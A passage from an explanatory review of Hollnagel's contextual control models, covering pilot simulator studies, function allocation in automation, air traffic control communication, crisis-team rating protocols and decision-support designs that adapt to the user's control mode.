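|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
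| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Tactical to strategic | 75% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
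| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

Crews 6 and 12 show the contrast most clearly. Crew 6 made time to deal with the engines. They evaluated the situation, acted, evaluated the result, acted again and finished with a recap. Crew 12 acted immediately with little evaluation, then turned towards the runway early, leaving themselves too little time to manage the engines. They went from opportunistic to scrambled control.

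Crews 1, 8 and 10 are harder to interpret, because each was in a different mode but all scored 57% for the engines. Crew 10 created plenty of time and acted on predictions, while crew 8 acted quickly, discussed little and limited their goals to what they had time for. Perhaps the score was too crude to separate these crews, or all three modes worked about equally well. A seven-item list is too short to tell, since each item is worth 14 percentage points. On the second approach, crew 10 scored 75%, crew 1 63% and crew 8 50%, the order their modes with the engines would suggest.

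Crew 11 managed the engines opportunistically and scored 29%, but on the second approach they gained time, planned further ahead and scored 75%. Crews handled the two activities largely at the same time, so a crew can be in different control modes for different activities.

Woltjer and colleagues also found that crews with higher scores moved between layers more often. Typically, a checklist or procedure prompted an action at the monitoring layer, the pilots discussed it at the regulating layer, and then they or the automation carried it out. The pilots then used the resulting instrument readings in their discussion of the plan. Crews with lower scores tended not to complete this sequence. Crew 5, for example, discussed the engines at length without establishing their condition or making a decision, a pattern the researchers labelled "Discussion and inaction".

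The crews also differed in how they followed up on the autopilot. Crew 6 had switched it off before the fault appeared. They later decided to switch it back on to reduce their workload, and then checked how it was performing. Crews 10 and 12 disconnected it when they noticed the fault and never reconsidered. Crew 10 still did well, so a missed follow-up does not always hurt performance.

The researchers did no significance tests, because neither the modes nor the scores form a scale with equal steps. A rank correlation does not need equal steps. For the nine crews in the table, it is roughly 0.7 for the engines and 0.9 for the second approach, depending slightly on how one orders the mixed modes. Both figures probably exaggerate the relationship, because the researchers chose crews only from the two ends of the range.

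The ratings also overlap with the scores, which raises a version of the circularity objection to the earlier experiments. A crew that reviewed its options earned a point from the experts, and the same review would have helped it count as evaluating in detail. Two of the researchers assigned the modes. For the layers, the coders tried schemes with three and five layers and kept revising until they fully agreed, so their agreement does not show that new coders would classify the same flight similarly.

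### Amsterdam or Brussels

In the other experiment, ten crews took off from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330. About nine minutes after departure, the oil temperature in engine 2 rose, and crews that did not respond within two minutes got a warning that required them to shut the engine down. Lightning then struck the aircraft, causing a fault in the thrust lever for engine 1 and making the autothrust, which sets engine power automatically, unreliable in a way that no manual described. Amsterdam was the convenient place to land, but the weather was better elsewhere. A storm was approaching Amsterdam, and crews could expect strong crosswinds and an early closure of the airport.

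Woltjer and colleagues give results for nine of the crews. Four diverted to Brussels and four landed at Amsterdam. The other, crew 104, tried twice to land at Amsterdam before going to Brussels.

The researchers divided activities into actions, which directly changed the situation, and planning. In the first five minutes after cancelling the flight, actions made up 48.1% of activity among the crews that landed at Amsterdam and 23.5% among those that landed at Brussels. In the last five minutes before choosing an airport, the figures were 38.3% and 11.5%. But the Amsterdam crews did not plan less overall, because in the time between those periods they carried out 90 planning activities, compared with 23 for the Brussels crews.

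The crews differed in what they planned. Some Amsterdam crews were occupied with the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, so the bad weather there was another surprise. Others chose Amsterdam quickly, after checking little more than its weather. The Brussels crews gathered information about their options early and took considerably less time to decide.

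Woltjer and colleagues describe the crews that stayed with immediate problems as "getting stuck". A crew can get stuck on a low layer and keep carrying out tasks without reconsidering the goal, or get stuck on a high layer and talk without acting, as crew 5 did in the 747. The remedy is to move between layers regularly and, after a surprise, to return quickly to the question of where the flight is going.

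The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The percentages for the first five minutes correspond to 13 of 27 activities and four of 17, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The later difference, 18 of 47 against three of 26, is harder to attribute to chance, but activities by the same crew are not independent observations. The researchers also report that crews with higher scores tended to do more targeting relative to monitoring. Yet crews 109 and 110, which both landed at Amsterdam, each recorded five targeting activities and 19 monitoring activities, a higher ratio of targeting to monitoring than three of the four Brussels crews had.

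The expert score has a more obvious problem, because one of its six items about anticipation gave a point for not landing at Amsterdam, so every crew that landed there lost a point. Removing this item narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The four Brussels crews would score between three and five out of five, and the other five crews two or three. Another item gave a point for collecting information about the weather at nearby airports. The researchers counted this as long-term planning, so their analysis and the score partly measured the same behaviour.

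They also changed the layers between the experiments. For the A330, they renamed targeting "goal setting" and monitoring "planning", then divided the activities in these layers into short-term and long-term planning. They report that this division gave more meaningful results than the original layers, but graphs of the two kinds of planning still showed no clear pattern. They identified the crews' strategies in a closer analysis after grouping the crews by expert score. Those strategies may describe the crews accurately, but they are not independent evidence that ECOM can be used to identify the better crews.

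### Why not just use the checklist?

Woltjer and colleagues argue that the expert score compares a crew's actions with what experts expected and records only whether each action happened. ECOM can also describe how the action came about and what it led to. In the 747, for example, crews 2, 5 and 11 all scored 29% for the engines. Crew 5 talked without acting, whereas crew 11's discussion, analysis and actions were poorly coordinated. An instructor would probably want to help these two crews in different ways, but could not tell them apart by their scores. Crew 12's score of 14% also does not show that an early turn had used up the time they needed.

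This is a good argument for describing crews in more detail, though an experienced instructor might notice the early turn without ECOM. But the researchers treat the agreement between their analysis and the experts' scores as a sign that COCOM and ECOM are valid, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that the scores are a crude measure of performance. They also say that some crews were certain not to fit, so a few mismatches would not have counted against the models.

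The researchers developed their explanations after they had recordings of the whole flight. A harder test would be to show new coders only the first few minutes after the bird strike and ask them to predict which crews would later run out of time.

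## Use in analysing and designing automated systems

Anyone who automates part of a job has to decide which functions people perform and which machines perform, a decision called function allocation. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better, under headings such as speed, memory, reasoning and power output. A designer can use this list to assign each function to whichever does it better. With COCOM or ECOM, the designer instead considers whether the people and machines together can keep control of the process, including when something unexpected happens.

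*Human factors in control* (Hollnagel, 2023) describes three principles for allocating functions between people and machines. Under the left-over principle, engineers automate whatever they can and people do the rest. Under the compensatory principle, which underlies Fitts's list, machines make up for human limitations. Hollnagel favours the complementarity principle, which says the allocation should preserve people's skills and help them stay in control. He also recommends deliberate overlap between human and machine functions, so that people can redistribute the work as needs change. In the gas network, for example, the operator and an automatic controller might both be able to adjust the regulator. The operator could then leave the regulator to the controller during a busy period, but would have to keep track of which of them was adjusting it.

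### How automating one layer changes the others

When cruise control takes over part of the tracking, the driver still has to choose the speed and now has to monitor the cruise control. The driver may also stop noticing when the car needs more power than usual, because cruise control supplies it without the driver pressing the accelerator.

Automation can also add information. Lundberg and Johansson describe a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. It adds a window to the screen without removing anything, so a controller who is short of time has to choose between sources.

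Hollnagel sets out what tends to happen when people or machines detect problems and when people or machines correct them.

| Who detects problems | Who corrects them | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The operator stays involved | Overload and delay |
| Person | Machine | Better correction of deviations | Dependence on the machine and loss of comprehension |
| Machine | Person | Less monotony | Dependence on the machine and poorer attention |
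| Machine | Machine | Works well in conditions the designers planned for | Loss of understanding and skill |

When a machine does both jobs, the operator gets little of the feedback they need to revise their construct. If the automation then meets a condition its designers did not plan for, the operator has to take over a process they no longer understand, probably with little time. These are general tendencies, and Hollnagel gives no figures for their strength.

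### Hollnagel's objections to replacing people

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) starts from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that designers who want to eliminate unreliable operators still leave them the tasks that cannot be automated. Designers also ask operators to check the automated system, even though it was installed because it does the job more reliably than they do. Hollnagel and Dekker add that designers often assume they can replace a person with a machine without affecting anything else. They call this the substitution principle and argue that it fails whenever the parts of a system interact.

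Hollnagel and Dekker's most detailed argument concerns inputs. A simple automatic system has fixed sets of states and accepted inputs. If the operator does something outside the accepted set, the system may do nothing, fall back on a default or enter an unanticipated state. Designers therefore restrict the operator to accepted inputs, for example with menus. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this forces people to act like machines, although people interpret the same display differently in different circumstances. The argument applies better to switches and menus than to software that accepts ordinary language, although such software can also misinterpret requests.

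In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and pilots and airlines did not know about the software. In COCOM's terms, the pilots had little chance of forming a correct construct in time, and their competence did not include a practised response.

Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that variation in how people work is an asset, because people use it to make up for gaps in a design. Hollnagel gives the example of an instruction to an arriving aircraft that takes 4.7 seconds in standard wording and 3.0 seconds in a controller's shortened version. With 50 arrivals an hour and 14 transmissions for each, there are 700 transmissions an hour. If each took as long as this one, the standard wording would take up about 55 minutes of every hour and the shortened version 35, not counting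 the pilots' readbacks.

The shorter wording may also be easier to misunderstand. Hollnagel accepts that the adjustments that make everyday work effective sometimes cause failures, so a designer who is told that variation is an asset still does not know which adjustments to permit. His alternative to Fitts's list also partly resembles it. He writes that people are good at anticipatory control and machines at compensatory control, which is a much shorter list of what each does better.

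### Explaining loss of control in air traffic control

In *Strategies in coping with complexity*, Kontogiannis and Malakis (2013) developed a system of behavioural markers, or observable signs of how people are working, for air traffic controllers. In a related account, they extended ECOM to explain how controllers lose control. They drew on earlier literature, field studies and observations of controllers at work, and grouped the strategies into four areas: keeping control of one's own actions, transferring control, coordinating with others, and changing to a new way of working when control breaks down.

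Kontogiannis and Malakis propose using their account in debriefings and in the design of new systems and decision aids. A debriefing that looked only for individual mistakes might miss a failed transfer between controllers. For example, one controller may pass an aircraft to a colleague in the next sector without mentioning that it is about to climb, even though both are managing their own traffic well. Their account is a way to organise observations, and they do not offer it as a tested way to prevent incidents.

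*Co-constructing safety* (Gyles and Bearman, 2025) examines how air traffic controllers communicate a change of goal to their colleagues. It analyses 27 incident reports from a major air navigation provider, each involving at least two controllers. When aircraft come too close together, the controllers' main goal has to change from efficiency to safety. The reports contained 27 exchanges that reflected such a change, but the controllers communicated about the goal itself in only one. In 13 they communicated a change of plan, and in the other 13 only a change in actions, so their colleagues had to infer the new goal.

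Nearly half of the exchanges were inefficient, for example because somebody had to ask for clarification. Gyles and Bearman propose, but have not tested, a formal way of communicating goal changes. It might prevent misunderstandings, but it would take time, and two aircraft on converging courses may be only seconds apart. All the reports concerned incidents, so they cannot show how often controllers change goals successfully without mentioning it.

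### Rating crisis teams

Lindbom and colleagues turned the criteria for the control modes into a protocol for rating teams. They tried it on 22 experienced firefighters taking a course for fire officers. Two teams of eleven acted as a command staff supporting an officer at the scene, first for a plane crash and then for a road accident involving a lorry carrying hazardous goods.

An evaluator watches recordings and rates every five minutes on whether the team seeks information, compares alternatives, follows a procedure or drops its plans because of something like an alarm. The team also answers a questionnaire about things the evaluator cannot easily see, such as its goals and whether it had enough time. Each answer counts towards one or more modes, and the mode with the highest combined score becomes the rating. The first team had these scores in two successive intervals of the plane crash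 exercise:

| Interval | Scrambled | Opportunistic | Tactical | Strategic | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 minutes | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Opportunistic |
| 30–35 minutes | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Scrambled |

The questionnaire answers were the same for both intervals, so the change came entirely from the recordings. Between 30 and 35 minutes, the evaluator judged that the team was seeking no information, which counts as scrambled. Lindbom and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to tell "no information seeking" from "not observed". If the evaluator had marked it as not observed, the scrambled score would have been 0.31 and the rating tactical, two modes higher.

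In the plane crash exercise, the first team was mostly opportunistic, with three scrambled intervals, while the second team stayed tactical throughout. Both teams were mainly tactical in the road accident exercise. The instructors also thought the second team was better and that both teams improved. This agreement is encouraging, but the trainers made the scenarios more stressful when a team coped well, so the teams did not face the same conditions. Lindbom and colleagues did not check whether two evaluators would give the same ratings, or whether higher modes led to better outcomes. They say the protocol needs more testing before anyone uses it to assess teams.

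### From working conditions to failure probabilities

Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), published in 1998, uses the control modes to estimate how likely people are to fail at a task. The analyst assesses working conditions, such as training and available time, and infers a control mode from them. Each mode has its own range of failure probabilities, so an engineer can include human performance in a risk assessment without predicting an operator's individual mental steps.

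The method relies on two links, one from conditions to control modes and one from control modes to failures. Feigh and colleagues' rescheduling experiment supports the first link better than the second, since time limits affected the reported mode but performance did not differ significantly between modes overall. The experiment was small and used students, so it cannot establish failure rates for trained operators, but it is a reason to seek direct evidence for the method's failure probabilities.

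Woltjer and colleagues report that Hollnagel called CREAM "obsolete" in 2022. He had moved on to other methods, particularly the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which analyses how ordinary variations in performance combine. In the same year, though, he described cognitive systems engineering, the approach behind COCOM and ECOM, as "still very much relevant".

### A display for each mode

The modes can also guide software design. In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett propose a system for airline operations managers, who often have 40 to 50 flights departing every hour. Existing decision aids help managers compare options or calculate an optimal schedule, but this requires time and precise information. Managers dealing with a major disruption may have neither, so the proposed system would have three settings.

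| Mode | What the manager has time to do | What the display should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Gather information widely and compare many solutions | Calculated solutions for different aims, comparisons with adjustable weights and a layout the manager can rearrange |
| Tactical | Follow a procedure and perhaps consider a few solutions | Support for the procedure, a warning when it no longer applies and a check of the solution |
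| Opportunistic | Respond to the most obvious problem | The flight in most trouble, a few important measures and a single click to delay or cancel a flight |

Feigh and Pritchett suggest that, in the tactical setting, a slightly worse but clearer solution could be preferable to the best calculated one. The best solution may depend on more factors than the manager has time to consider, and the manager may reject a solution they do not understand.

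There is no setting for scrambled control because they regard opportunistic control as the lowest mode that software can support. This leaves out the managers who most need help. Even a simple display might help someone in scrambled control, for example by showing that they have ten minutes when they think they have two.

Feigh and Pritchett were still designing a prototype when they described the system, and planned to test it with working managers. Users would select the setting themselves, because the researchers had found no observable sign of a person's mode that software could use. People could rate their own mode to some degree, but changing the setting takes attention, and a manager who has misjudged the available time may choose the wrong setting.

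### Machines that detect the user's mode

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology looked for a sign in the timing of people's actions that could help AI agents adapt to the people they work with. They asked 21 students to reset four progress bars by typing a code, each within its own time window. The students could see only the bar under the cursor, so they had to keep track of when to reset the others. After three minutes, the bars moved faster and needed resetting in a different order.

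The researchers measured the delay between a window opening and the student starting to type. The average fell from 3.22 seconds in the first minute to 2.34 in the third, then rose to 3.46 in the minute after the change. The researchers had expected the delays to become more variable at that point and then to settle as students learned the new pattern. Instead, the delays kept becoming less variable, and the average stayed at about the same level until the end.

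The measure therefore responds to a harder task, but it is not clear that it measures awareness of time. Faster bars could lengthen the delays simply because more of them need attention at once. A long delay can also reflect good planning. In the easier period, one window stayed open for 44 seconds, so a student could sensibly deal with a more urgent bar first. The researchers did not assign any student to a control mode, but they planned to do so using machine learning, with physiological measures and self-reports as additional data.

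*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements, then adjusts the level of automation in response. The developers tested it on 14 people. The system measures vigilance instead of control mode. A controller can be fully alert and still have no idea what to do next, so restoring attention may not restore control.

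### Locating control in time

ECOM separates the layers of control but does not show when information arrives or when somebody can act on it. Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework adds a timeline on which an analyst marks perception points, where the operator can receive information; decision points, where the operator can decide; and action points, where the operator can affect the process. Johansson and Lundberg had already used such points to describe three empirical examples. The three types of point correspond roughly to evaluating, choosing and acting in Hollnagel's comparison of durations. The framework also places each point on one of six levels, from the properties of physical objects to the overall understanding of the situation.

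Lundberg and Johansson first applied it to a landing clearance in a control tower simulator. The controller reads the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar, checks the wind and scans the runway. All this information is on the lowest level, but the controller has to decide on higher levels whether the landing can go ahead as planned and whether the aircraft is clear to land. The automation doesn't help the controller get from the information to these decisions.

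Their other example is a prototype for managing heavy drone traffic over cities. The operator sees a heat map of congestion or noise and can set a limit on it, and the system then allows fewer drones to take off. The information, the decision and the action are on the same level, which makes the adjustment easy. If the designers kept the heat map but required the operator to approve each drone, the operator would have to work out which refusals would relieve the congestion. If they removed the heat map, the operator would have to estimate congestion from the positions of individual drones.

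The automated version creates a different problem, because an operator who doubts the system's decision has to look at lower levels to find out how the system reached it. Lundberg and Johansson therefore recommend showing how the levels relate to one another as well as the information on each.

They also use the order of the points to distinguish feedforward from feedback control. A decision before a perception point indicates feedforward, and a decision after it indicates feedback. This rule is too simple, because predictions also start from information. A gas operator who reads a demand forecast and then fills the storage tank perceives something before deciding but is still using feedforward control.

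The framework could also help a machine work out what a person is doing, though this remains a proposal. Eye movements alone may be ambiguous, because an air traffic controller looks at the same objects in different tasks. A landing clearance identifies the task more clearly. Once the controller gives one, the system could check whether they had scanned the runway and whether its own sensors had detected anything there. This is probably easier than detecting a control mode, because the system needs only the requirements of one procedure, not a measure of how well the controller is managing overall.

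When Lundberg and Johansson published the framework, they had applied it only to short episodes such as these. They had not used it through a complete design cycle or measured how much work it takes compared with other methods. They expected that analysts would need software for longer episodes with several simultaneous processes.
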